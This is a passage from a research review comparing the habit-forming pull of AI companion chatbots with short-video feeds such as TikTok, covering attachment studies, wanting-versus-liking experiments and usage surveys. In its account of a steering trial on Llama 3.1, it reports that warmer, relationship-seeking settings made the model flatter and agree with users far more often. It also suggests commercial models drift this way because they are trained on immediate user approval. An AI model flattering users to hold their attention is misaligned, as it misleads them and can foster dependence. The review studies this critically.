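Alcívar Ponce and colleagues kept better records, registering their plan in advance and having two reviewers independently screen the studies. Based on the 14 studies they included, they judged that the evidence does not establish emotional dependence on a chatbot companion as a clinical disorder. But they included only studies that were free to read and in which a companion had changed or disappeared. Their review can therefore describe how people react to such a loss, but not how many companion users would react that way.

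### Feeling understood

According to a leading theory, two people grow closer when one reveals something personal and the other responds in a way that makes the first feel understood, validated and cared for. Psychologists call this feeling perceived responsiveness. Because the theory concerns what the person confiding perceives, a chatbot could in principle produce the same closeness without understanding or caring about anyone.

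Smith and colleagues describe an experiment in which people rated written responses to accounts of good and bad personal experiences. They found the AI-generated responses more compassionate and responsive than those written by humans, even trained crisis-line workers. But the participants were only judging written replies, and writing a good reply is easier than sustaining a relationship.

Studies of live conversations have had more mixed results. In one study, people shared good news with a chatbot or a person. Those who knew they were talking to a chatbot felt about as connected as those talking to a person. People also preferred a supportive conversation with ChatGPT to an unsupportive one with a human. In another study, people disclosed their feelings to a partner they believed was either a chatbot or a human, and their mood improved equally either way.

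In a third experiment, participants talked for 20 minutes with a person face to face, with a person online or with Replika. The Replika conversations were the most positive in tone, but people found the human partners more responsive and liked them more. Smith and colleagues suggest that a chatbot's attention is worth less because it is unconditional, and that part of the thrill of a new friendship is that the other person could have chosen someone else.

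If that is right, a companion that always approves lacks a reward that even a mildly interested stranger can offer. This resembles the slot-machine argument about uncertain rewards. But friends are also often reliably kind, and few people would prefer a friend who was rarely warm.

The experiments also used different chatbots, which may explain some of the disagreement. These chatbots all predate the current models, which write more fluently and remember more, so an older Replika's poor results are weak evidence about today's companions. People's beliefs about who they are talking to also matter. *Development and psychometric evaluation of the AI emotional engagement scale* cites research in which AI created closeness comparable to that between humans under some conditions, but the effect changed considerably when people thought they were talking to an AI.

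In one experiment that allows a rough comparison with video, participants spent 15 minutes talking to a companion chatbot built on GPT-3, chatting with a person online, watching videos or doing nothing. The chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as the person did, and more than the videos or doing nothing. Li and colleagues report that feeling heard helped to explain the benefit of AI companions in this line of research. The experiment measured relief from loneliness rather than habit, and assigned videos are a poor stand-in for a feed tailored to someone's tastes. Still, it suggests that a lonely person could open a companion app for relief that a video wouldn't provide.

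### Attachment anxiety and signs of dependence

People with high attachment anxiety fear rejection and want a lot of closeness and reassurance, while people with high attachment avoidance are uncomfortable with closeness and prefer distance. *Techno-emotional projection in human–GenAI relationships* cites research that found both tendencies in how people relate to AI.

A chatbot that answers immediately and will keep discussing the same subject might appeal especially to an anxious person. Heng and Zhang surveyed 504 Chinese adults to investigate this. According to PsyPost's *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use*, participants completed questionnaires on attachment anxiety, emotional attachment to the AI they used, and problematic use, such as trying and failing to cut back. A fourth questionnaire measured how readily they attributed human qualities to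 nonhuman things, with statements such as "I think AI is alive".

In one survey, more anxious people tended to be more attached to the AI, and more attached people reported more problematic use. Dashnaw's *Why the Anxiously Attached Fall for Chatbots* adds that anxiety did not predict problematic use among people who rarely saw human qualities in AI. Dashnaw, a therapist, concludes that people are addicted to responsiveness, but the survey can't show that because participants answered everything at about the same time. Heavy use might have increased their attachment rather than the other way round, or something else, such as a recent breakup, might have increased both their anxiety and their chatbot use.

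Other surveys have found similar results. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* describes a study of 364 users that distinguished emotional attachment from functional attachment, which was associated with the quality of the system and its information. People with stronger emotional attachment scored higher on technology addiction, while functional attachment was unrelated to it. This supports treating companionship separately from reliance on an assistant for work.

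In *Not a Silver Bullet for Loneliness*, Ciriello, Gal and Turel (2026) surveyed 277 active users of AI companions and found that the link between loneliness and intimacy with the chatbot depended on the user's attachment style and age. The survey measured everything only once.

In a survey of 123 Replika users that Smith and colleagues cite, people who rated their relationship with the chatbot more highly also reported more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms. This fits the idea that the bond itself keeps people using the chatbot. *Human 2.0?* describes a separate survey in which users who felt they gained more well-being from an AI friend also tended to rely on it too much.

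The Replika result is less alarming than it sounds. A happily married person who feels low when a spouse is away might score as having a withdrawal symptom on a questionnaire about a product. Attachment theory would roughly predict a link between relationship quality and missing the partner in any good relationship. The researchers also recruited the 123 users from social media groups about companion chatbots, where devoted users are probably overrepresented because people who had tried Replika and stopped using it had little reason to be there.

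### A firmer hold or ordinary company

Attachment to a chatbot could do more to keep people using it than any reinforcement schedule. When a companion's replies turn bad, a user who is attached to it has a reason to stay and help, as people do when a friend is having a bad week, while a user who cares only about the replies has little reason to stay.

Smith and colleagues cite a study that looks like an example of this. Its researchers sampled 120 posts from the Replika forum, with about 3,000 comments, and found that some users were frustrated at having to repeat themselves but kept coaching their companions to remember basic facts, including the users' own names. These users may have persisted, rather than giving up as learning theory alone might suggest, because the coaching worked often enough to be worth repeating. People who had given up on Replika were also less likely to be on the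 forum.

*Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* suggests another way the bond could strengthen. A chatbot gives a steady impression of understanding with very little friction, and vulnerable users may come to expect the same from people. If friends then seem inattentive by comparison, the chatbot becomes more attractive. This is a plausible theory rather than an observed sequence.

Alternatively, researchers may be giving a clinical name to ordinary companionship. People confide in friends, miss them and rearrange their evenings to see them, and nobody treats this as a disorder. Yan cites critics of the term "AI addiction" who object to treating new or intensive use as a medical problem before anyone has shown that it impairs people's lives. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* also points out that people with the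 same amount of use may be using a chatbot for casual enjoyment, for some extra reassurance or as a central means of managing distress.

The bond may also depend as much on the user as on the product. Smith and colleagues observe that studies of existing users generally reach favourable conclusions about connection and support, while people assigned to use a chatbot for a study generally lose interest quickly. The few people who were looking for what a chatbot offers can become strongly attached to it even if most new users tire of it.

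Most of the research can't distinguish attachment to a chatbot's replies from attachment to the figure itself, because it records how people feel about the chatbot and not what they do when they could get equally good replies elsewhere. A better test would give long-standing users a companion with the same abilities and memories but a different name and personality. If they settled in within a few days, the replies probably mattered more to them than the figure. If they left or kept asking for the old companion, the figure itself mattered. The experiment would be hard to justify because it might cause real grief, and it could reveal an attachment without showing that the attachment was harmful.

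The equivalent test for a feed would be to remove a viewer's favourite influencer. The viewer might well be upset, but the next swipe would still bring up a video, perhaps from someone similar. People's habit of using a feed therefore probably depends much less on any single figure than their habit of using a companion chatbot does.

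## Experiments that separate wanting from liking

Surveys of attachment rarely show whether people go back to a chatbot because they enjoy it or because they feel driven to. Two teams have tried to measure wanting and liking separately, one with TikTok and the other with chatbots.

### How wanting can outgrow liking

People often relapse into drug use months after withdrawal has ended. This is hard to explain if people start taking a drug for pleasure and continue to avoid withdrawal, which was the usual account of addiction for much of the twentieth century. Robinson and Berridge proposed their incentive-sensitisation theory in 1993 partly to explain these relapses. The theory holds that in some people, repeated drug use makes the brain's dopamine system react more and more strongly to the drug and its cues. This change, called sensitisation, can last for years after the person stops taking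 the drug. Because dopamine drives wanting and not liking, the person comes to want the drug more without liking it more.

The theory predicts that wanting comes in bursts rather than constantly, mostly when something reminds the person of the drug in a setting where they could take it. Flight attendants who smoke, for example, typically don't crave a cigarette on a long flight until the end approaches. The theory also doesn't predict that everyone will become addicted, and only 25% to 40% of people who try heroin do.

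People can even want a drug without knowing it. Robinson and Berridge describe an experiment in which cocaine users could press either of two buttons. On one day, one button gave saline and the other a dose of cocaine too small to feel. The users said both were worthless and insisted they were trying them equally, yet they pressed the cocaine button more.

Some of the most direct human evidence comes from patients with Parkinson's disease. Up to 45% of those who take drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors may develop strong new urges, which can lead to compulsive gambling, shopping or internet use. Some patients also crave far more of their dopamine medication than doctors prescribe, but they don't necessarily like it more than other patients do.

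Robinson and Berridge originally meant the theory to cover only drugs. They now believe some people can also become sensitised to an activity, partly on the evidence that gambling cues set off unusually strong reactions in the reward circuits of compulsive gamblers. They also report that a cue attracts rats more when a reward follows it half the time than when one always does. This fits the argument that a feed's uncertain rewards create more wanting than a chatbot's reliable replies, though a finding in rats is weak evidence about people watching short videos.

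### Effort and spoilt rewards

The simplest way to measure wanting is to ask people how much they want something, but they may answer based on how much they enjoy it. Many researchers therefore measure how hard people will work to get it. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* (2015) describes an experiment in which heterosexual men could press keys to keep a photograph of a face on the screen longer. The men rated beautiful men and beautiful women as equally attractive but worked harder to keep looking at the women.

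Some evidence also suggests that effort reflects the theory's kind of wanting more closely than ratings do. In *Dopaminergic and opioidergic regulation during anticipation and consumption* (2020), researchers gave people drugs that block dopamine or opioid signals. The drugs affected how much physical effort people put in for a reward, but not how much they said they wanted it.

*Guidelines for assessment of affect-related constructs* (2023) warns that effort, as a measure, mixes motivation with behaviour, which is a problem when the aim is to explain behaviour. If the only evidence that people want TikTok is the effort they make to get access to it, it would be circular to say they make that effort because they want it.

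The usual test for habit is to make the reward less appealing and see whether the behaviour continues, as in the stale popcorn experiment. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026) describes a version in which mice learned to press a lever for a flavoured liquid food. The experimenters then let them drink either that flavour or a different one for 45 minutes, and counted how often they pressed the lever when it no longer produced anything. A mouse acting out of habit would press about as often in both cases. Mice with little training pressed less after drinking the flavour they had worked for, so they were still pressing to get the food.

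This kind of habit is surprisingly hard to produce in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018) reports five failed attempts. In one procedure, people trained for one or three days, then ate Fritos or M&M's until they turned down another bowl. A few days of training may not be enough to build a habit as strong as one someone has had for years.

The spoiling test can also miss an addiction. In *Intact corticostriatal control of goal-directed action in Alcohol Use Disorder* (2020), people could tilt a vending machine to get snacks. The researchers tried to put them off one snack with a video of it crawling with waxworms. This didn't work on the first five participants, so the researchers also had people taste the snack with a bitter solution. As the title indicates, people with alcohol use disorder could still adjust their actions to the snacks' value. But the spoiled reward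 was a snack, so the result doesn't show how they would respond to spoiled alcohol.

Persistence doesn't prove habit either, since the popcorn eaters may have had other reasons to keep eating. Robinson and Berridge describe another possible reason, a strong, sensitised urge to get the reward.

### Clicking for TikTok

*Does social media use show established neurocognitive signatures of addiction?* (Gunschera, Mehrhof and colleagues, 2026) used both methods on TikTok users. Participants repeatedly chose whether to click a mouse at a set speed for a set time in return for points. The easiest task required 30% of a person's top clicking speed for 8 seconds, and the hardest required 90% for 17 seconds. Success earned two to five points. Participants who refused waited just as long and got one point. The researchers told participants that the more points they earned, the more of a later break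 they would spend on TikTok or Netflix instead of reading magazines.

A statistical model separated the influences on each choice. The value of an offer, V, depends on how much a person cares about extra points and how much they mind extra effort. A further term, α, represents their readiness to accept offers in general. The chance of accepting is

1 / (1 + e^−(α + V)).

When V is 0, a person with an α of 1 accepts 73% of the time, compared with 50% for a person with an α of 0. Gunschera and colleagues used α to measure wanting. To measure liking, they asked people during the break how pleasant the platform was at that moment.

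In the first experiment, 95 people aged 18 to 27 did the task once for TikTok and once for Netflix, about a week apart. The second involved 235 TikTok users in Britain and the United States. When given the statement "I feel addicted to TikTok", 122 agreed and 113 disagreed. Both groups worked for normal TikTok and for a version spoiled by making it grey and silent.

The table below gives the main results, with effect sizes in standard deviations. The last column shows which hypothesis the data support and by what ratio. The researchers regard ratios below 3 to 1 as only anecdotal evidence.

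| Comparison | Effect size (95% interval) | Data favour |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting, TikTok against Netflix | 0.09 (−0.10 to 0.28) | No difference, 2.9 to 1 |
| Wanting, normal against spoiled TikTok | −0.01 (−0.13 to 0.12) | No difference, 6.6 to 1 |
| Wanting, self-described addicts against others | −0.16 (−0.40 to 0.08) | No difference, 1.5 to 1 |
| Gap between wanting and liking, TikTok against Netflix | 0.37 (0.17 to 0.59) | A difference, 145 to 1 |
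| Gap between wanting and liking, self-described addicts against others | 0.02 (−0.21 to 0.25) | No difference, 3.6 to 1 |
| Effect of spoiling on wanting, self-described addicts against others | −0.20 (−0.45 to 0.04) | A difference, 1.1 to 1 |

The one clear difference in the table is that the gap between wanting and liking was larger for TikTok than for Netflix. This resembles the pattern in drug addiction, but it arose because people liked TikTok less, not because they wanted it more. Gunschera and colleagues conclude that the result doesn't support the theory, which predicts that wanting will rise.

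People were still willing to work about as hard for something they enjoyed less, possibly because they expected to enjoy TikTok more than they did. They did the clicking before the break, so it may have reflected how much they enjoy TikTok at home. They rated their enjoyment during the break, when they were using the app in a laboratory and had to stop three times to answer a question.

The self-described addicts didn't fit the theory either. They liked normal TikTok more than the other group, by 0.41 standard deviations, and their liking fell further when the researchers spoiled it. If they had been scrolling out of habit, spoiling should have affected their wanting less than other people's. It appeared to affect their wanting more, but the evidence was too weak to be conclusive. Scores on the most widely used questionnaire for social media addiction were also almost unrelated to wanting,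 with correlations of 0.01 and 0.04 in the two experiments.

The finding that self-described addicts want TikTok no more than other users has the weakest evidence of the null results, at 1.5 to 1. The figure in that row is negative, and in the last row a negative figure means a larger effect among the self-described addicts. If the researchers coded wanting in the same way, the addicts wanted TikTok slightly more, as the theory predicts. The researchers recruited enough people to detect differences of about 0.4 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.5 between the groups in the second, so they could easily have missed a smaller one.

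The measure of wanting also has a problem. Removing the colour and sound reduced people's liking by almost one standard deviation, yet they were just as ready to click for that version. This could mean that nearly everyone, including people who don't feel addicted, pursues TikTok regardless of its value. A simpler explanation is that α mostly measures how willing someone is to click when the alternative is to sit and wait. In that case, α would hardly change with the reward, and finding equal wanting for TikTok and Netflix would be weak evidence of how much people want either.

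The setting may matter as well. If wanting comes in bursts set off by cues, a task lasting about half an hour might miss the pull someone feels when they see their phone beside the bed. This objection applies less to the second experiment, because people took part online and scrolled through TikTok for a minute and a half before each round of clicking.

Ihssen and Wadsley (2021), in *A reward and incentive-sensitization perspective on compulsive use of social networking sites*, found that wanting, but not liking, predicted how often people checked these sites and how problematic their use was. This is closer to what the theory predicts than the result from Gunschera and colleagues. The two findings may be compatible, since Ihssen and Wadsley studied everyday use of social networking sites in general, while Gunschera and colleagues studied clicking for a few minutes of TikTok. Together they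 leave open whether feeds produce excessive wanting, but they give little support to the stronger claim that TikTok affects its users much as a drug would.

### Four weeks with a warm or cold chatbot

The fullest attempt to separate wanting from liking in chatbot users is a randomised trial run in Britain between April and June 2025. Researchers enrolled 2,028 adults, chosen to match the population in age, gender and race, and paid them to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Of the 1,996 who had at least one conversation, 91% completed the final session. A separate group of 1,506 people had only one session and answered further questions about a month later.

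The researchers wanted to vary only how much the chatbot behaved like a friend. They used an open model, Llama 3.1, and found a pattern in its internal activity that corresponded to relationship-seeking behaviour, such as showing emotion and taking a personal interest in the user. Adding this pattern while the model was running made it warmer, and subtracting it made it more distant and tool-like. The researchers could set the pattern's strength precisely, and in simulated conversations the model kept its manner even when a user asked it to change.

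The trial used five settings: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either their emotional lives or British politics, and to use a chatbot that either remembered earlier conversations or started afresh each time.

After each conversation, people rated how likeable and engaging the chatbot was. Every Friday, they rated how much they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". The researchers called this separation distress and used it as their main measure of wanting.

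At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions about 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the end of the month, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had come to find the relationship-avoiding versions more engaging. Separation distress rose over the month among people with relationship-seeking versions, even as they came to feel less understood. They also ended the month about 6 points out of 100 more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. A single session had no clear effect on this interest a month later.

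The 0.5 warmth setting had the strongest effects on engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship, while the warmest version had weaker effects. The researchers compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people can feel when a robot looks almost human. A chatbot that claims to have had its own experiences may put people off in a similar way.

Commercial models may be moving towards the most effective setting. The researchers had an AI model grade the replies of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by nearly one point a year on a ten-point scale. Recent models matched a setting of about 0.3 in the trial, on average. One likely reason for the rise is that companies train models on users' immediate approval, which favours whatever people enjoy in a first conversation.

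Giving the chatbot memory had no effect on most outcomes, though it made people see the chatbot as slightly more of a friend. People did notice the memory, rating how well the chatbot remembered them at 84 out of 100 with it and 33 without. Even when the chatbot had no memory, they thought the relationship-seeking versions remembered them better. This counts against the claim that personalisation is what hooks people, at least for this kind of memory over one month. Someone who has two years of shared history with a companion chatbot might respond differently.

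The trial can't show that warmth alone caused the effect, because making the model more relationship-seeking also made it agree with users and flatter them more. The rate of this sycophancy rose from 37% to 89% across a somewhat wider range of settings than the trial used. The experiments on approval in conversation suggest that agreement can be rewarding in itself, so some of the effect may have come from the chatbot agreeing with users.

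### Saying goodbye, and well-being after a month

The researchers also measured attachment through behavior. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers were about to shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took time and earned participants nothing extra. Even so, 44% said goodbye, and they reported much more separation distress than the others (66 out of 100 versus 36).

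The moderately warm version received the most goodbyes. But the researchers found no significant difference between the relationship-seeking versions as a group and the relationship-avoiding ones, because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. Some may have done so out of politeness or curiosity about its answer. About 16% of those who said goodbye to the coldest version felt more negative afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

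Over a month of use, the chatbots' warmth had no discernible effect on people's emotional or social health, as measured by standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, general well-being and social connection. If people had wanted the warm chatbots because they were good for them, their well-being might have improved. People felt slightly better right after talking to a warm chatbot, but this benefit shrank as the weeks went on.

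People who discussed their emotional lives ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Their emotional health was about the same as that of people who had only one session, while those who discussed politics did better, so the difference doesn't show that the emotional conversations were harmful. The researchers suggest that talking about feelings took the place of conversations that would have helped more, though they hadn't randomly assigned people to the one-session study or the month-long one.

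### How to read the 23%

The researchers also tracked how each person's liking for the chatbot and separation distress changed. Both rose in 45% of people and fell in 18%. Another 14% came to like the chatbot more but felt less distress at parting from it. The remaining 23% came to like it less but became more distressed when the conversations ended, which the researchers describe as a sign of "dependency formation".

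The 23% figure counts everyone whose distress at parting from the chatbot rose while their liking for it fell, even if either change was slight, so it doesn't show that chatbots make 23% of people dependent. Some people would show this combination by coincidence. Distress rose in about 68% of participants and liking fell in about 41%, so if the two trends had been unrelated, about 28% of people would have shown both. The actual figure is lower because people who grew to like the chatbot more also tended to become more distressed at parting from it.

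Comparing the groups is a better way to judge the effect of warmth. The researchers calculated the number needed to harm, which is how many people have to be exposed to something for one additional person to have a bad outcome. It was 23 for relationship-seeking chatbots compared with relationship-avoiding ones, a difference in risk of about 4 percentage points (1 divided by 23). The figures imply that roughly 25% of people with a warm chatbot and 21% of those with a cold one showed the pattern. Most of the 23% who showed it overall would therefore probably have done so with either version.

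The effect was larger when a warm chatbot also discussed emotional subjects, as a companion app would. Compared with a cold chatbot that discussed politics, the number needed to harm was 11, a difference of about 9 percentage points (roughly 27% against 18%). If that difference held across millions of companion users, it would affect many people. But "harm" here means a pattern in questionnaire answers, and the trial found no matching decline in well-being.

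### Do chatbots show the addictive pattern when TikTok doesn't?

These experiments don't support the conclusion that chatbots produce the pattern of rising wanting and falling liking found in addiction and that TikTok does not. The main reason is that the two teams measured wanting so differently.

Gunschera and colleagues measured how readily people worked for TikTok, while the chatbot researchers relied mainly on what people said they felt. Someone can be sad that a holiday or an enjoyable evening class is over without feeling compelled to go back, or want something intensely without being sad when it ends. Half of the participants in the second TikTok experiment said they felt addicted, but they didn't clearly differ from the rest on the clicking task. Chatbot users who reported separation distress might not have stood out on such a task either.

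The chatbot trial's closest equivalent to paid effort was the goodbye, which also showed no significant overall difference between the warm and cold versions. The two teams' results on what people did were therefore closer than the headline findings suggest.

The timing of the distress raises another doubt. Most of the rise came in the last week, when the whole study was ending, so people may have been reacting to the end of a paid activity they had done every weekday for a month. This can't easily explain why warm chatbots produced more distress than cold ones, since the study ended for everyone. But it weakens the case that the rise was a craving that was building steadily and would have continued.

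The participants were also at different stages of use. The TikTok users already had accounts, so any sensitisation could have happened years before the experiment. The chatbot trial started people on a new product and followed them for a month. That design is better for observing how wanting grows, but a month may be too short to see what it leads to. The TikTok researchers used Netflix for comparison, while the chatbot researchers compared warm AI with cold AI, and warm chatbots could be more habit-forming than cold ones but still less habit-forming than a feed.

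To compare the two fairly, researchers could have the same people click to earn time on TikTok and time with a companion chatbot. They could then spoil both, by removing TikTok's colour and sound and making the chatbot's replies flat and forgetful. Repeating the test after a month of use would show whether wanting had grown faster for one. But they would first need to show that their measure of effort responds to a change in the reward, which α did not when Gunschera and colleagues spoiled TikTok.

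The chatbot trial is stronger evidence on a narrower point. Because the researchers randomly assigned the chatbot's manner, its warmth, or something that came with it such as flattery, almost certainly caused the increased interest in AI companionship. That interest was a stated intention, and it rose by about 6 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers measured nothing after the conversations ended, so the trial can't show how many of the people who said they wanted a companion went on to use one without being paid.

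## Usage records and surveys that follow users over time

Researchers rely on surveys and the companies' own records to learn how people use feeds and chatbots when nobody has asked them to. Experiments lasting between half an hour and a month can't show this. Most of these surveys and records show how often and for how long people use each product, and a few show who is still using a chatbot a year later.

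### How often young people use feeds and chatbots

The most useful surveys cover the same people's use of both chatbots and social media. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, published one in December 2025. According to The Star's *Survey* (2025), 28% of American teenagers used chatbots every day, including 16% who used them several times a day or almost constantly. Tubefilter's *Teens worry about the amount of time they spend on social media* (2025) reports that about 20% used YouTube almost constantly. The 16% includes teenagers who used chatbots only several times a day, so YouTube alone had more near-constant users than all chatbots combined.

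"Almost constantly" could describe a teenager who checks YouTube every half hour or one who leaves it playing during homework. A chatbot can't run in the background like this, because it responds only when someone writes to it. The gap between the two products may therefore partly reflect how easily each fits around other activities. YouTube use also includes searching for a particular song or maths lesson, as well as watching an algorithmic feed.

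Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that advises families about media, surveyed 1,211 people aged 9 to 17 about how they spent their free time. In its October 2026 report, it found that more of them watched short videos daily than did any other activity it measured (Common Sense Media, 2026). AI use was less regular. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), Common Sense Media's research director, Supreet Mann, reports that 77% of teenagers had used AI in their free time and 47% did so at least weekly, or about six in ten of those who had ever tried it.

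An earlier survey by the same nonprofit, Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), was carried out in March 2026 and found that 29% of teenagers used AI daily. It counted every kind of AI, including the summaries that Google shows above its search results. More of the young people had used those summaries than had used a chatbot (75% against 67%). Someone who looks up a football score every day and reads the summary could count as a daily AI user, so the 29% figure is weak evidence of how many teenagers use chatbots daily.

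Gallup's November 2026 survey covered more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 72% said they spent their time online scrolling through short-form content, mostly on TikTok and Instagram. In the United States, Canada and Britain, 20% used AI daily, and nearly half had used it no more than a few times in the past month. Daily use was about 35% in Japan and Italy and almost 40% in Brazil.

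Gallup's 20% is lower than Pew's 28%, even though Gallup's survey is a year more recent and covers AI in general. The two surveys questioned different age groups in different ways, so the difference is not evidence that chatbot use has fallen. It shows that either figure could easily be off by several points. The gap between feeds and chatbots looks too large for such errors to explain, at least among young people.

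Chatbots are also newer, and people are still adopting them. TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026) reports another Pew survey, in which 49% of American adults used chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier. Daily use may be low because some people haven't yet found much to do with a chatbot, and many could become daily users later. Feeds haven't obviously lost users to chatbots. Tubefilter notes that a larger share of teenagers used YouTube, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat, WhatsApp and Reddit in 2025 than the year before.

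### How long they spend

The figures for time are closer than those for frequency. Mann reports that young people who had used AI on the day before the survey spent about an hour with it. The closest figure for a feed comes from the market research company eMarketer. Flores-Marquez's *US Teen Digital Habits 2026* puts teenagers' time on TikTok at 1 hour and 18 minutes a day. For social media users aged 18 to 24, Flores-Marquez's *US Digital Habits by Generation 2026* gives 58 minutes on TikTok and 59 on YouTube. These are commercial forecasts, and eMarketer sells them to companies that advertise on the platforms, so it has no particular reason to underestimate the time people spend there.

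An hour with AI and 78 minutes on TikTok are not directly comparable. The hour is an average over only the people who used AI that day. If a third of teenagers used it on a given day, the average over all teenagers would be about 20 minutes. The 78-minute forecast is probably an average over all TikTok users, including on days when they don't open it. Counting both in the same way would therefore widen the gap.

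On the other hand, judging by the one-hour average, a chatbot seems able to hold a teenager's attention for about as long as a popular feed once they open it. Feeds may be ahead mainly because more people return to them every day. This reading is tentative because the average relies on young people's memory of the previous day and could reflect a few very long conversations among many short ones.

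Usage records provide some evidence that the TikTok forecast is about right. Masood and colleagues' volunteers saw 332 videos a day, which would take between 83 and 111 minutes at three or four videos a minute. This is somewhat above the forecast, which makes sense because the volunteers were regular users.

Totals for social media as a whole are much higher. AllSides' *Teens Spend Average of 4.8 Hours on Social Media Per Day* (2023) reports a 2023 Gallup survey in which American teenagers said they spent an average of 4.8 hours a day across seven platforms. The average ranged from 4.1 hours at age 13 to 5.8 at age 17, and girls reported almost an hour more than boys. These totals may count the same hour twice if someone scrolls through Instagram while a YouTube video plays. Even so, a typical teenager almost certainly spends several times as long on social media as on AI.

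### Frequent use without much enjoyment

Of all the screen activities in the October survey, AI had the widest gap between how many young people used it and how many enjoyed it. Only 11% of teenage users and 15% of users aged 9 to 12 enjoyed it "a lot". Mann suggests that young people use AI as a tool, like a search engine or word processor, and wouldn't expect to love it. This explanation is simpler than the idea that users have come to want AI more than they like it, though the gap resembles that pattern at first sight. Teenagers may also feel ambivalent about using AI.

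The survey also had young people pick the single platform they would find hardest to give up. YouTube was the choice of 32% of teenagers and 66% of the younger group, while just 4% picked ChatGPT, the most popular chatbot. This supports the tool explanation, because if the gap came from excessive wanting, young people should be reluctant to give AI up.

A question that allows only one answer doesn't measure how attached people are to their second choice. In Common Sense Media's March survey, 20% of young AI users, and 42% of daily users, thought a month without AI would be somewhat or very hard. Some who expected difficulty were probably thinking of homework, since 16% of those who used AI for homework had difficulty starting or finishing it without AI. The survey didn't include the same question about feeds, so we can't tell whether 20% is high or low by comparison.

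### Companion apps and assistants

Before large language models became widespread, researchers mostly studied companion chatbots on a small scale. In *Can We Be Friends with Mitsuku?*, Croes and Antheunis (2021) had people talk to the chatbot Mitsuku repeatedly over three weeks, and found that they warmed to it less as the novelty wore off. Skjuve and colleagues (2021, 2022) interviewed people who had chosen to use Replika, and described relationships that deepened as users confided more. The studies differed in their participants as well as their chatbots, since people who keep using Replika for months have already decided that they like it.

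MIT Media Lab's *Supportive?*, a later survey of 404 regular users of companion apps, gives a better idea of how often such people use them. Only 15% used them every day, while 42% used them a few times a week. More than 90% said their sessions lasted under an hour. Twelve percent had come to the apps to cope with loneliness, and 14% used them to discuss personal problems and mental health.

Only 15% of regular companion users came back daily, while 28% of all American teenagers used some chatbot every day. The difference is understandable because an assistant is useful for many more things. A student has homework most days but may feel like talking to a fictional character only on some of them. The survey provides little evidence that the typical companion user is unable to stay away, though it can't rule this out for the daily users.

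Young people also use AI for practical purposes much more regularly than for emotional ones. Among the AI users in Common Sense Media's March survey, 24% used it for fun every day and 21% used it for schoolwork every day. Only 5% discussed their feelings or personal problems with it every day, although 37% had done so at some point. In Gallup's survey, 82% of young people had used AI to look things up, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Most people who had AI companions gave the relationship a middling rating.

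Some surveys produce much higher figures because they define emotional use more broadly. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) describes a survey of 5,500 students aged 9 to 17 by the JED Foundation, a mental health charity. Nearly two-thirds used chatbots both for schoolwork and as companions or when they felt stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. A 15-year-old in Texas told NPR that he had been so scared of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK. He would count towards the JED Foundation's figure, but there is no reason to think he would keep asking once he had his result.

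### A small group of heavy ChatGPT users

The company that runs a chatbot has the most complete record of how people use it, and few outsiders can check its findings. In 2025 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published an analysis of its users alongside a trial it ran with MIT. Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis* reports that the analysis covered more than 4 million conversations and included a survey of 4,076 people. OpenAI used automated classifiers to look for signs of emotional involvement in the conversations, then compared the results with the survey answers.

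Most users treated ChatGPT as they would any other software. Signs of trouble appeared mainly among the 10% who spent the most time with it. Heavier users tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent, and to spend less time with other people. According to MIT Media Lab, only a small group of people in the accompanying trial had emotional or personal conversations with ChatGPT.

An average over all users is therefore a poor measure of emotional dependence on ChatGPT. Suppose that one user in twenty relies on it for company and talks to it for two hours a day, while the other nineteen each ask questions for ten minutes. The average would be about 16 minutes a day, which matches neither the heavy user nor the others. A study of a few hundred ordinary users might include only a handful who are emotionally dependent on it.

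Someone who spends all day writing software with ChatGPT would also be in the top 10%, so not everyone in that group should be treated as emotionally dependent. Jason Phang, one of the OpenAI researchers, warned Platformer that the results were preliminary correlations. The people who agreed to be surveyed might also have differed from those who refused. ChatGPT has changed a good deal since early 2025, so the proportions may be different now. However, the finding that emotional use was concentrated in a minority agrees with the newer surveys of young people.

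### What Character.AI users were doing a year later

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, friends, mentors or romantic partners. Stanford researchers surveyed 1,131 of its users and obtained chat logs from 244 of them for a study published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. According to PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026), just under 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using the chatbots. Yet about half described their chatbot as something like a friend, companion or romantic partner, and users sought emotional and social support in more than 80% of the transcripts the team reviewed.

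People who donate their chat logs may not be typical, but the gap between 12% and 80% suggests that a user's stated purpose does not reliably predict what happens in the conversations. For example, someone who opens the app for entertainment might end up telling a fictional character about their divorce.

Intense use was associated with lower well-being among people who had few friends and relatives to confide in. People who were more willing to share sensitive information with the chatbots also tended to have lower well-being. The survey couldn't show which came first.

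*Living with AI Companions* surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and invited them back about a year later. Of the 439 who returned, 331 (about three-quarters) still used the chatbots and 108 had stopped. That is a high rate of continued use for an app after a year.

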